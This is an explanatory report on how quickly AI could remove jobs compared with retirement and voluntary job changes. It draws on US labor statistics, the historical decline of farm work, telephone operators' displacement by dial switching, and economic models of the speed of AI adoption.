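# Political Consequences of AI Job Losses That Come Faster Than a Generation Retires

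## How many job losses retirement can absorb

Machines have shrunk many occupations over the past two centuries. Where the decline was slow, much of it happened as older workers retired and their children took other jobs; farming is the usual example. Artificial intelligence (AI) could shrink some occupations much faster. If it removes jobs faster than workers retire, people would lose their work at 35 or 50 instead of leaving it at 65. How would that affect politics?

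This had not happened across the US economy by mid-2026. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, which they revised in November 2026, found that occupations whose exposure to AI had risen most had not lost employment relative to others by June 2026, though they had fewer workers under 30. (Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. It is not a count of jobs lost.)

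*Displacement* here means losing a job, or the chance to get one, because a machine or program now does the work. The *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, uses the word differently. It counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. By that count, 7.4 million Americans were displaced from 2023 to 2025. The figure includes many people whose job loss had nothing to do with technology, and it leaves out people who lost only the chance to get a job.

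*Incumbents* are people already working in an occupation, and *entrants* are people looking for their first job in it. *Attrition* is shrinking a workforce without layoffs, by not replacing those who retire or quit, as when an office stops hiring typists. A *cohort* is everyone born in the same year or span of years. *Generational turnover* is the replacement of retiring workers by young people, who may enter different occupations, as when typists retire and their daughters become nurses. Research on job loss and voting often discusses *populism*, which is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. It exists on the left and on the right.

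### Who has to leave

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Data Definitions* divide the people who leave an occupation into those who leave the labor force, mostly by retiring, and those who transfer to a different occupation. An occupation's net change in employment is then the bureau's simple sum: everyone who comes in, minus everyone who goes out. The official sum does not separate a worker who chose to go from one who had no choice. To see how many had no choice, rearrange it:

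**forced exits per year = jobs removed − retirements − voluntary moves to other occupations**

If departures from an occupation match or exceed job cuts, nobody has to be forced out. Suppose employers cut 40,000 jobs in a year when 30,000 people retire and 15,000 move to other work. Employers then have 5,000 vacancies to fill, even though the occupation is shrinking. Such vacancies are common, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations*, because workers keep leaving.

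The relation assumes that nobody new enters the occupation. Once no spare vacancies remain, each entrant hired takes a place that an incumbent would have kept, so forced exits rise by one. Attrition therefore protects incumbents only if employers hire few or no entrants, who then need other work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the options by who bears the loss. A hiring freeze or an unfilled vacancy protects people inside the occupation and shifts the loss to those outside it, while a dismissal falls on someone who has already begun a career there.

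The relation also gives only a minimum for layoffs, because it treats everyone in an occupation as working for one employer. A retirement at a firm in Ohio does not help a worker whose firm in Texas has closed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. About a third of them lost it because of a closure or relocation, and their employers could seldom have used attrition instead.

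### One million workers, slowly and quickly

Suppose an occupation has 1,000,000 workers, spread evenly over the ages 25 to 64. There are 25,000 workers of each age, so 25,000 retire each year. Suppose also that AI eventually removes half the jobs and, for now, that nobody moves to another occupation by choice.

If the 500,000 jobs disappear over 20 years, employers cut 25,000 a year. That equals the number of workers who retire each year, so nobody has to leave in mid-career. But the occupation can't take any new entrants during those 20 years, so by the end its youngest worker is 45. The 500,000 young people who would have joined it have had to find something else to do.

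If the same 500,000 jobs go in five years, employers cut 100,000 a year. Retirement still covers only 25,000 of those cuts a year, or 125,000 over the whole period. The other 375,000 workers must leave in mid-career, and 125,000 would-be entrants must look elsewhere. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) builds an economic model on this comparison, holding the total number of jobs lost fixed and varying only the speed of the losses.

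People who lose a job in mid-career often find work again. Among people in the bureau's survey who had lost a job they had held for at least three years, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working in January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. Of the people who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

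Official forecasters expect most declines to be much slower than in the five-year case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that office and administrative support, the group with the largest expected loss, will shed 752,100 of its roughly 18.8 million jobs (4 percent) between 2025 and 2035. If those workers were spread evenly by age, about 470,000 would retire each year, while the group would lose an average of 75,000 jobs.

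### Adding the people who move anyway

Workers often change occupation, and this affects the result more than retirement does. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, followed moves between occupations in US survey data from 2018 to 2024. In occupations with high AI exposure that the government expected to decline, 10.1 percent of workers changed occupation each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used a lower rate, 6.4 percent, in its projections for 2016 to 2026, partly because it counts only moves between major occupational groups. A bookkeeping clerk who becomes a secretary, for example, is not counted.

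The table applies both rates to the million-worker occupation. It also applies half the higher rate, to cover the case where half of the recorded moves are not really voluntary. Each rate applies to the number of jobs at the start of each year. Retirements stay at 25,000 a year, which assumes that the people closest to retirement neither move nor lose their jobs.

| Half the jobs go over | Retirements | Forced exits, no voluntary moves | Forced exits, 5.05% move each year | Forced exits, 6.4% move each year | Forced exits, 10.1% move each year |
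|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 125,000 | 375,000 | 173,000 | 119,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 years | 50,000 | 450,000 | 362,000 | 338,000 | 273,000 |

At the full 10.1 percent rate, the five-year decline forces out only 19,000 incumbents, all in the last two years. In the first three years, more people leave voluntarily than employers need to shed, so employers could avoid even those forced exits by leaving the early vacancies empty. A ten-year decline requires no forced exits at any of the three rates. Normal turnover falls far short only when half the jobs disappear in about two years.

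A decline in jobs that outpaces retirement therefore need not put large numbers of people out of work. This is a real objection to the more alarming versions of the scenario, but its strength depends on whether people would keep moving to other work at the usual rate, and on what work they would move to. There are several reasons to doubt that they would keep moving at that rate.

The 10.1 percent figure counts every change of occupation, including those of workers who were laid off and had found a different kind of work by the following year. Subtracting these workers from forced exits treats their layoffs as voluntary. No study in this literature cleanly measures how much of the 10.1 percent is voluntary, so the 5.05 percent column is only an illustration.

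Song and colleagues found that 38 percent of the movers who left declining occupations landed in another declining one. If AI shrank only one occupation, this would make little difference to the count. If it shrinks many at the same time, a worker who moves from one to another takes a job there, and someone else has to leave. Suppose all the declining occupations lose half their jobs in five years and 38 percent of moves are from one of them to another. The rate of moves that help absorb job losses then drops from 10.1 to about 6.3 percent, and forced exits in the example rise from 19,000 to about 125,000. Even fewer people would move in a general hiring slump, because there would be fewer jobs to move to.

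Aging also makes job losses harder to absorb. In the bureau's model, a woman in her late twenties with a degree and a healthcare job has a 4 percent chance of switching occupation in a year, compared with 1.2 percent by her early sixties. The workforce of an occupation that takes no entrants gets older every year, so the share who move by choice should fall just as employers are relying on those moves. Retirements should rise, which would offset part of the decline.

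Rates of moving between jobs also change over time. In Australia, 7.2 percent of workers changed employer in the year to February 2026, down from 7.7 percent a year earlier, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Job mobility continues to decline into 2026* (2026). The release describes a decline going back to the 1970s, with some peaks around times of economic uncertainty. These figures count changes of employer, which may not involve a change of occupation.

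The example understates departures in one respect. Only 2.5 percent of its workforce leaves the labor force in the first year, all by retiring at 65. The bureau's figure for 2016 to 2026 was 4.7 percent, because younger people also stop working, for instance to study. Adding the 6.4 percent who change occupation gives 11.1 percent a year. If that rate held, an occupation closed to entrants would halve in about six years without layoffs. Six years is probably near the minimum, because the estimate assumes that people keep leaving at a steady rate and that those who change occupation can find other work.

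Workers who leave a shrinking occupation without being laid off can still lose earnings. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) followed 2.4 million American workers from 2000 to 2020. Those who started in an occupation that went on to shrink by a quarter or more earned about 5 percent less over the period, although they worked slightly more quarters. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) found a loss of 4.7 percent between 2007 and 2024. These declines took place over roughly two decades, so the estimates are a guide to the effects of slow declines and may understate those of fast ones. The American study also found that the growth or decline of a parent's occupation had much less to do with the occupations their children entered, which reflects generational turnover.

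### From job losses to politics

Slow and fast job losses leave different people aggrieved. When jobs disappear through attrition, the losers are mostly young and scattered, and many may never know that they would have had a particular job. Layoffs happen on a particular date at a particular employer, often in one town, and the people laid off have colleagues in the same position. Mid-career losses therefore seem likely to be easier to organize around, though whether they change how people vote is an empirical question.

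Job losses from AI may change what people think of AI, their government and those they blame. These attitudes can affect how people vote, and votes can affect the positions that parties adopt. Job losses may also lead to laws and workplace agreements that change the balance between jobs removed and workers who retire or move voluntarily. A law or union contract that slows the use of AI reduces the number of jobs removed each year. Early-retirement offers increase retirements, and retraining is meant to increase voluntary moves. A rule against layoffs shifts the loss onto new entrants.

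All of this depends on AI removing jobs within years, a case the official projections do not cover. In its article on the 2024 to 2034 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will change the job market at its historical pace, which has usually been gradual, and says its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change."

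## How farm work declined across generations

American farming lost most of its jobs over several generations. It employed 71.8 percent of the country's workers in 1820 and 6.0 percent in 1960, according to the US Department of Agriculture's census tables, *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent*. The share fell in every decade, but the number of farm workers kept rising until 1910.

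| Year | Farm workers (millions) | Share of the labor force (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.1 | 71.8 |
| 1860 | 6.2 | 58.9 |
| 1900 | 10.9 | 37.5 |
| 1910 | 11.6 | 31.0 |
| 1930 | 10.2 | 20.9 |
| 1940 | 8.8 | 17.1 |
| 1950 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| 1960 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

The counts cover people aged 10 and over up to 1910, and 14 and over from 1930.

The share of workers in farming fell between 1820 and 1910 without anyone having to leave a farm, because the labor force grew by about 34 million and nearly three-quarters of the additional workers took up other work. After 1910 the number of farm workers fell too, slowly at first, then by about 1.4 percent a year in the 1930s, 2.5 percent in the 1940s and 5 percent in the 1950s.

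If workers' ages are spread evenly, as in the million-worker example, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Retirement could therefore have covered the losses until about 1950, provided that few young people took up farming, but it could not have covered the losses of the 1950s. On the same assumption about ages, roughly a million people must have left farm work before retirement age in that decade, and more if any newcomers joined.

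Better technology explains most of the decline in farm work. Tractors had replaced animals by 1970, and new fertilizers, pesticides and breeds raised output, according to *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (Effland and Dimitri, 2005). The number of farms fell from 5.9 million in 1945 to 2.9 million in 1970. *Farm Labor, Human Capital, and Agricultural Productivity in the United States* (Wang, Hoppe and colleagues) reports that farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2017 while the labor used fell by nearly 76 percent.

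Most people who worked on farms had no employer who could lay them off. Three-quarters of the 6.3 million people working on farms in the census week of 1959 were farm operators or unpaid members of their families. When a farmer retired and no child wanted the land, a neighbor could buy it, and the job disappeared without anyone being laid off. The average farm grew from 146 acres in 1900 to 441 in 2000. Farmers could still lose their livelihoods in mid-career. Crop prices collapsed in 1920 and 1921, and the bankruptcies that followed drew farmers into national politics.

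### Separating new workers from job changers

Economists split the fall in farming's share of employment into two parts. *Between-cohort* change happens when workers retire and the new ones who replace them are less likely to farm. *Within-cohort* change happens when people who are already working leave farming for another job. In a chapter written with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman, Vindas Quesada (2019), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, calculates each part by adding up over all cohorts:

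**within-cohort part = sum of (cohort's average share of the workforce × change in the cohort's farm share)**

**between-cohort part = sum of (change in the cohort's share of the workforce × cohort's average farm share)**

Suppose a workforce has two cohorts of equal size. Sixty percent of the older workers and 40 percent of the younger workers farm, so farming employs half of everyone. Twenty years later, the older cohort has retired and a new cohort of the same size has started work. The share of the original younger cohort who farm has fallen to 30 percent, and only 20 percent of the new cohort farm. Farming now employs 25 percent of workers.

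In this example, the share of the middle cohort working in farming fell by 10 points. That cohort is half of the workforce, so its move out of farming contributed 5 points of the 25-point fall. The other 20 points came from replacing people of whom 60 percent farmed with people of whom 20 percent did, so between-cohort change accounts for 80 percent of the decline.

The split does not show why people left farm work. A man who left for a better wage and a man who lost his farm to the bank both count as within-cohort change. It also does not link parents to their children, since a cohort includes the children of both shopkeepers and farmers.

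### How much of the decline came from new cohorts

Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), in *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, made this split for 47 countries, rich and poor. They studied the movement of workers between all sectors, including the move out of farming. More than half of this overall movement happened between cohorts. Half of the movement within cohorts was over by age 30, and most of it by age 40. Roughly a quarter of the total shift therefore happened among people over 30.

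The later chapter with Vindas Quesada covers the United States from 1870 to 2010 and 59 other countries. New cohorts account for 53 percent of the shift between sectors in both the United States and the international sample. Their share is higher for farming alone, at 71 percent in the United States and 66 percent elsewhere. For manufacturing it is only 36 and 23 percent, so factory employment depended much more on people changing jobs.

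Young people accounted for much of the switching between sectors within cohorts, partly because more of them were working. When Vindas Quesada set aside the size of each age group, the contribution of switching fell with age only until 40 or 50, then rose again.

In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021) found that the share of men in farming fell by about 2.1 percent a year, and that new cohorts accounted for 56 percent of the decline. Their main sample covers 52 countries over 27 years on average. They looked only at farming and only at men aged 25 to 59. They wanted people who had finished their education, and they left out women because women's low employment in many countries would have made the comparison less clear.

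That figure may count an effect of age as a difference between generations. Older men may stay in farming because changing jobs is harder at 55 than at 30, whatever year they were born. Age is the current year minus the year of birth, so researchers cannot separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year from data alone, without a further assumption. Porzio and his coauthors assumed that age makes no difference in the early years of a career, up to about 29. With that correction, the contribution of new cohorts falls to 38 percent.

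The correction lowers the figure to 27 percent in middle-income countries and 34 percent in low-income ones, but leaves it at 59 percent in the nine high-income countries.

The uncorrected figure, 56 percent, is the better guide to how much of the decline retirement and replacement can absorb. If older farmers keep farming while young people take other work, farm employment still shrinks as the older farmers retire, even if the two groups differ only in age. The corrected figure, about 40 percent, measures how much of the decline came from differences between generations other than age.

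New cohorts account for roughly half of the decline in farm work across countries, so it is too strong to say that the decline came mainly from farmers' children taking other jobs. Many of the others who left were young. The American figure is higher, at 71 percent, but it is not corrected for age and is an average over 140 years, including the period when the number of farm workers was still growing.

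In Indonesia, Porzio and colleagues found no systematic tendency for men to leave farming as they grew older. Almost all of the decline in farm work came from young men who didn't take it up. In Brazil, by contrast, large numbers of men left farming during their working lives.

### What gave young people somewhere else to go

Young people need a reason to choose other work and the means to get it, and schooling may have supplied some of both. In the countries that Porzio and his coauthors studied, people born ten years later had about one more year of schooling on average. Each additional year of schooling was associated with about 10 percent less farm employment in a cohort. Together, these figures imply a fall of roughly 1 percent a year, about half of the total decline.

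A correlation like this could arise because families expected farming to shrink and kept their children in school. To test whether schooling itself mattered, the researchers studied what happened after countries raised the age of compulsory education. They estimated that one extra year of school due to these reforms cut a cohort's farm employment by almost 17 percent, but this estimate is unreliable because the reforms only weakly predicted schooling.

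The evidence from Indonesia is stronger. The government built 61,000 primary schools between 1974 and 1978, more in some districts than in others. Children young enough to benefit fully got more schooling in districts with more new schools. An extra year of school lowered their chance of working in farming as adults by 6.3 percentage points.

These estimates compare people with more schooling to people with less, so they don't show what happens when a whole generation gets more schooling. If many young people leave farming at once, farms have fewer workers and must pay them more. Food also becomes more expensive, which makes farming more profitable. Both changes keep some people on the land who would otherwise have left. In *Human capital growth*, Porzio and Rossi (2022) explain that this is why the growth of skills across cohorts accounts for about 40 percent of the decline in farm employment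 when wages and prices are held fixed, but about 20 percent once they adjust.

Schooling grew partly because farming declined. New crop varieties raised farm productivity from the 1960s onward, and children in the countries that gained most from them stayed in school longer. Porzio and Rossi estimate that about half of the growth in skills was a response to farms needing fewer workers. They warn that if other sectors cannot employ better-educated young people, the result is frustration and wasted skills.

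Other researchers give schooling a smaller role. Vindas Quesada divided Americans into 16 groups by sex, marital status and education. Changes in the size of these groups explained only 10 percent of the decline in farming, far less than birth cohort did. *Rural-Urban Migration and Structural Change* (Budí-Ors 2024) models Indonesia's economy using surveys that followed people for two decades. Without a cost of changing sectors in the model, older workers left farming at about the same rate as younger ones, despite having less schooling. On this account, the young were more likely to work elsewhere mainly because they had no farming career to give up.

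Whatever the role of schooling, young people could avoid farming only because jobs were available in other occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000* shows that farmers and farm laborers together fell from 33 percent of American workers to 1.2 percent, while clerical workers rose from 5.2 to 17.4 percent and professional and technical workers from 4.4 to 23.3 percent. AI may now shrink some of the occupations that farmers' grandchildren entered.

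Many Americans also moved out of rural areas, where 60 percent of the population lived in 1900 and 21 percent a century later. But some people left farming without leaving the countryside. By 1970, 54 percent of American farm households had some income from work off the farm, according to Effland and Dimitri, so a family could reduce its dependence on farming gradually.

Budí-Ors found something similar in Indonesia. Over about five years, 18.5 percent of rural farm workers moved into other rural jobs and only 2.7 percent into non-farm jobs in cities, while 21.3 percent of rural non-farm workers moved into farming. In his model, farming's share of employment fell by 30 percentage points when people could migrate and by 28 points when they could not. Migration made more difference to the next generation. Migrants' children got more schooling than the children of people who stayed, earned more,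 and were less likely to farm.

Young people also need to see the change coming. In the model by Vindas Quesada, Hobijn and Schoellman, workers entering the labor market know that changing sectors later will be expensive, so they choose industries where they expect wages to grow. This makes the economy change faster than it would if retraining were free. But when the change speeds up unexpectedly, more workers crowd into services, wages there are lower for decades than they would have been, and older service workers lose the most.

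### When experienced workers can switch too

Whether mid-career workers can move into growing occupations depends partly on how different the new work is. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods when technology increased demand for certain occupations in the United States. One began in 1900, when electricity and assembly lines were changing manufacturing, and the other in 1980, with the spread of information technology.

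The researchers measured how heavily each occupation depended on the industries that used the new technology, and tracked employment among men for about 40 years. In the manufacturing period, the most exposed occupations grew quickly, and men of all ages moved into them. The response among men aged 16 to 29 was only 21 percent larger than among those aged 30 to 64. In the period after 1980, employment in the occupations that used information technology most did not grow faster than in other occupations until after 2000. Nearly all of the eventual growth came from younger men, whose response was 124 percent larger than that of older men. The estimates for older men were too small to distinguish from zero.

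A breakdown by birth cohort shows the same pattern. Movement common to all cohorts accounts for almost all of the shift into manufacturing occupations, while differences between cohorts account for all of the shift into occupations that use information technology.

Wages in the occupations that used information technology most rose quickly in the 1980s, at least ten years before employment did. This suggests that employment lagged because employers could not find enough workers, not because demand was slow. Adão and his coauthors attribute the shortage to the skills required. They scored each occupation by how much manual, routine and cognitive work it involved, and calculated how different the growing occupations were from all the others. The manufacturing jobs were similar to what other workers already did, but the jobs that used information technology were not.

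This makes the transition slow. When experienced workers can't do the new jobs, employers offer higher wages, which encourage young people to train for those jobs. But the workforce changes only as fast as young people enter it and older workers retire. In the model fitted to both periods, the gains from a new technology also come later and go mostly to future generations.

There are no comprehensive data on what jobs involved in 1900, so the researchers assumed that occupations kept roughly the same ranking by type of task between then and 1980. The link between information technology and unfamiliar tasks is also only moderately precise. But other explanations fit less well. Moving to a new job was probably harder in 1900, when it often meant leaving the countryside for a city. German surveys show that older and younger workers in similarly exposed occupations use computers about equally,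 so the technology does not seem to have favored the young as such.

The comparison may also help explain why farm workers could leave farming in mid-career during the early twentieth century. If factory work resembled what men already did, a man of 40 could take a factory job. This is an inference, because the study does not follow farmers separately.

In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) expect workers' adjustment to AI to depend on the application. Some AI tools, such as language models, may be easy to use with the skills workers already have, so they could adapt faster than they did to information technology. More advanced systems may require skills that few people have, in which case young people entering the workforce would again do most of the adjusting.

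Both cases concern occupations that grow because of a technology. People who lose their jobs to AI would also need those occupations to hire them. A 50-year-old bookkeeper could most easily move to a job that resembles bookkeeping, but AI might soon be able to do that job too. Song and colleagues found that many Americans already move from one declining occupation to another.

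## What changes when displacement takes years instead of decades

If jobs disappear in years instead of decades, many more people have to look for new work in mid-career at the same time. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, argues that this increases the harm as well as bringing it forward, because more of the people who lose their jobs give up and never work again.

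### Why faster losses do more harm

Levy Yeyati assumes that firms adopt AI along an S-shaped curve. A few firms start, many follow at about the same time, and the last ones trail behind. He writes κ, the Greek letter kappa, for the speed of adoption. If "affected jobs" are the ones that AI eventually takes, then:

**share of affected jobs lost per year = κ × share already automated × share not yet automated**

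Suppose κ, the speed of automation, is 0.4. When firms have automated a tenth of the affected jobs, they are cutting 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.6 percent, of all affected jobs a year. The rate peaks at the halfway point, at 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent a year, and then falls. The peak is always a quarter of κ, so doubling κ doubles the peak. With a higher κ, the same total number of jobs is lost in less time.

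In the model, people who lose a routine job join a queue of workers who are retraining and looking for other work. Some find non-routine jobs. Others, whom Levy Yeyati calls discouraged workers, leave the labor force for good.

If people always gave up looking for work at the same rate, the speed of job losses would not affect how many gave up. Suppose that each year 20 percent of the queue finds work, as in his simulations, and 5 percent gives up. Five of every 25 people who leave the queue have then given up, so one displaced worker in five drops out whether the jobs go in five years or fifty.

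Faster displacement does extra harm because a larger share of people in the queue give up each year. When people join the queue much faster than others leave it for jobs, finding work gets harder. Wages in non-routine work also fall as retrained people arrive, so there is less to gain from staying in the queue. If these pressures raised the yearly rate of giving up from 5 to 15 percent while 20 percent a year found jobs, 15 of every 35 people who left the queue, or 43 percent, would have given up.

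Levy Yeyati simulates a slow and a fast case, and in both AI eventually takes 35 percent of all jobs. In the slow case (κ = 0.15), losses peak after 20 years and about 7 percent of the working-age population permanently leaves the labor force. In the fast case (κ = 1.00), losses peak after three years and about 15 percent permanently leaves.

Non-routine wages fall further at first under fast adoption, because many retrained workers enter these jobs at once. After about 33 years, they are higher than under slow adoption, because so many people have given up looking for work that fewer compete for the jobs. They end 15 percent below their starting level under fast adoption and 20 percent below it under slow adoption. Comparing only the final pay of people with jobs would therefore make fast adoption look better, because it leaves out those who gave up.

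Total pay hardly differs between fast and slow adoption. When Levy Yeyati adds up all labor income over time, the fast economy is ahead until about year 76 and ends 0.7 percent behind. The argument for slower adoption therefore depends on what he sees as the other harms of leaving the labor force for good: worse health, fading skills and the loss of social insurance.

### Why firms would move too fast

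Faster adoption brings the gains in output sooner. But the total amount of automation is fixed, so each further increase in speed adds less benefit, while the harm to workers keeps growing. Levy Yeyati shows that an intermediate speed is best for society and that firms acting on their own will adopt faster than that.

Suppose four banks in a city automate their call centers in the same year. Each bank compares what it will save with what the system costs. None of them counts how much harder its layoffs make it for other people to find work, the cost of people never working again, or the lower pay of workers already in the kinds of jobs its former employees will take.

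In his example, the best value of κ is 0.36 and the market speed is 0.90, which he labels illustrative. That market speed is well above the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that he derives from surveys of AI adoption. At the bottom of that range, firms would move slightly more slowly than his best speed. The claim that firms move too fast therefore follows from the model's logic, and the size of the gap between the market speed and the best speed is unknown.

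Levy Yeyati would expand retraining first, before job losses peak, rather than simply slow the technology. If retraining works better, an economy can absorb faster losses. He also mentions liability rules, sector-specific standards and the timing of government purchases as ways to influence the technology's speed. Other economists have studied taxes that slow automation.

### What the result depends on

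These results come from a model and depend heavily on some of its assumptions. Levy Yeyati picks a plausible value for how strongly crowding makes people give up, but he has not estimated it. He leaves the test, a comparison of countries that adopt AI at different speeds, to later work. He also sets the yearly cost of permanent exit at five times the cost of unemployment. He notes that if the two costs were equal, the best speed might be no lower than the market's.

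The basic model also leaves out new kinds of work, so displaced people can get non-routine jobs only by accepting lower pay. Levy Yeyati adds new tasks in an extension, which raises demand for workers and supports wages. Fewer people then give up, and the best speed rises. New tasks prevent the fall in wages only if there are enough of them, however quickly they appear.

Automation makes the economy more productive, which should raise demand for the workers who remain. Levy Yeyati makes another simplification by leaving this effect out of his wage calculations, because AI's share of income is small in the early years. He says this exaggerates both the fall in wages and the case for intervening.

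Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues reach a much calmer conclusion in *Labor, Despite AI*, using a different model. They simulate 20 years in which AI becomes 90 percent cheaper to adopt, the exposure of jobs to it rises ninefold, and a further shock affects the data that firms use to automate. Even with all three changes, displacement does not become widespread and long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent, partly because workers retrain. They estimate that AI and labor strongly complement each other, whereas in Levy Yeyati's model AI only replaces routine workers. Unemployment rates also usually exclude people who have stopped looking for work, the group Levy Yeyati worries about most.

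Nobody retires or starts a career in Levy Yeyati's original model, so people who give up on work shrink the workforce permanently. In a real economy, someone who gave up at 45 would reach retirement age within 20 years, and the young people then entering work would never have held the lost job. The damage could last for the rest of a displaced worker's career without being permanent for the economy.

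Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* (2026) adds age to the model, assuming that older workers give up more readily and complete retraining less often. Outcomes therefore get worse as the pool of displaced workers ages, even if the retraining system is as good as before, and fast adoption adds to the problem through crowding. The assumption fits the Bureau of Labor Statistics' finding that, among workers who had lost long-held jobs, those aged 55 to 64 were less likely to be working again than younger ones.

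### Comparing adoption with retirement

Levy Yeyati's curve can be used to estimate how slow adoption would have to be for retirement to keep up, though the calculation here is not his. In the million-worker example, 2.5 percent of the original workforce retires each year. The peak annual loss is a quarter of κ, so keeping it to 2.5 percent requires a κ of at most 0.1. On an S-curve of this kind, going from 10 to 90 percent of the affected jobs takes about 4.4/κ years. With κ at 0.1 or below, that is at least about 44 years, longer than the 40 years each person in the example works.

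The table applies the same steps to shorter periods. It assumes that AI takes every job in the occupation, that nobody new enters, and that nobody moves to other work by choice. The last column adds up the difference between job losses and retirements in the years when losses are larger.

| Years from 10% to 90% | κ | Peak loss per year (% of affected jobs) | Jobs lost beyond what retirement covers (%) |
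|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 5.5 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 11 | 57 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 22 | 74 |

Employers could lower these figures by stopping hiring before the losses began, but over a ten-year span, peak losses are still more than four times as large as retirements. Levy Yeyati's best speed, 0.36, corresponds to a span of about 12 years and peak losses of 9 percent a year, so he is counting on retraining to absorb most of the losses.

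If an occupation loses only half its jobs, the peak halves as a share of the whole workforce, and retirement alone can absorb the losses if they are spread over about 22 years. Voluntary moves would shorten that period, as long as the people who left could find work elsewhere.

### What happened to telephone operators

The replacement of telephone operators shows how the same job losses affected people at different stages of their careers. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born women with jobs did this work, mostly for AT&T, then the largest employer in the country. Between 1920 and 1940 the company installed dial equipment in over half its network, one city or exchange at a time. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the final switch took minutes.

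*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers more than 2,800 cities with at most 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephones by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched. To see what happened to the women who already held these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers matched them using family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhood.

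Ten years after a census recorded them as operators, women in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than women in other cities. For women who were over 25 at that census, the gap was 12 to 14 points. These older women were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of their lost operator jobs. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

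Few operators moved to another job in the telephone industry or to a switchboard at another company. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the occupations of former operators elsewhere. Older operators were more likely to move away.

The losses were much smaller for young women who came along later. Feigenbaum and Gross found no change in the share of women aged 16 to 25 who had jobs after a city switched. More became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard, and more became waitresses, which paid less. The youngest were more likely to end up in the lower-paid work. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

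The evidence for later cohorts is imprecise. The estimated change in the share working is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss as large as the whole fall in operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear drop in wages, though they could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The growth in other jobs makes it more plausible that young women found work.

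AT&T could have avoided many layoffs by relying on turnover, which its internal memos recorded at up to 40 percent of operators a year. If the company stopped hiring when it began preparing to convert an exchange, two or three years of turnover at that rate would remove 64 to 78 percent of the operators before the switch. This is a calculation from the memos. The census, taken every ten years, does not show which women AT&T laid off and which left by choice. Still, high turnover would have done little to help a 35-year-old operator who had meant to stay.

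Each switch to dial was sudden, but the change was slow across the country. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, and the last manual exchanges closed in 1978. An S-curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures has a κ of about 0.12, or about 38 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, which is close to the pace of retirement. The telephone industry even went from about 135,000 operators in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, and it still had about 153,000 in 1940.

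So the operators' experience does not show what happens when an occupation disappears quickly everywhere. In the 1920s, at least, young women in a city that had just switched to dial were looking for work while offices across the country were still hiring. In the cities hit hardest by the first years of the Great Depression, the switch did lower young women's employment. Adjustment was also weaker in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. If AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once, entrants might face conditions more like those in the hardest-hit cities.

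### How places recovered from Chinese imports

American factory towns give a more recent example, with a different cause. Imports from China grew quickly in the 2000s, and areas that made competing goods lost many manufacturing jobs. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used administrative records from 2000 to 2019 to follow both the areas and the workers who had lived there.

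After 2010 the areas gained more jobs in other sectors than they had lost in manufacturing, so total employment rose above its earlier level. But Autor and colleagues also found that the share of people with jobs stayed lower than it would otherwise have been, and that manufacturing continued to shrink.

Former factory workers contributed little to the recovery. Most of the new workers were young adults and immigrants taking their first job in the United States, and many had been below working age when the imports arrived. *Places versus People* finds that native-born Hispanic workers and women were also overrepresented. The displaced workers did not fully regain their lost earnings.

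Fewer people moved into or out of these areas through 2019, although economists often expect people to leave an area that loses its jobs. Most of the workers who were there when the imports arrived stayed and grew older while the local population and economy changed. Local job counts can therefore look healthy while many of the people who lost their jobs are still worse off.

These findings partly support Levy Yeyati. He cites earlier research on the same imports as evidence that people leave the labor force for good, but the later records show that most of the affected workers stayed in it and earned less. The older telephone operators fit his account better, since many of them stopped working. Fast displacement may therefore end some people's careers and reduce others' pay, and his model may put too much weight on people leaving work.

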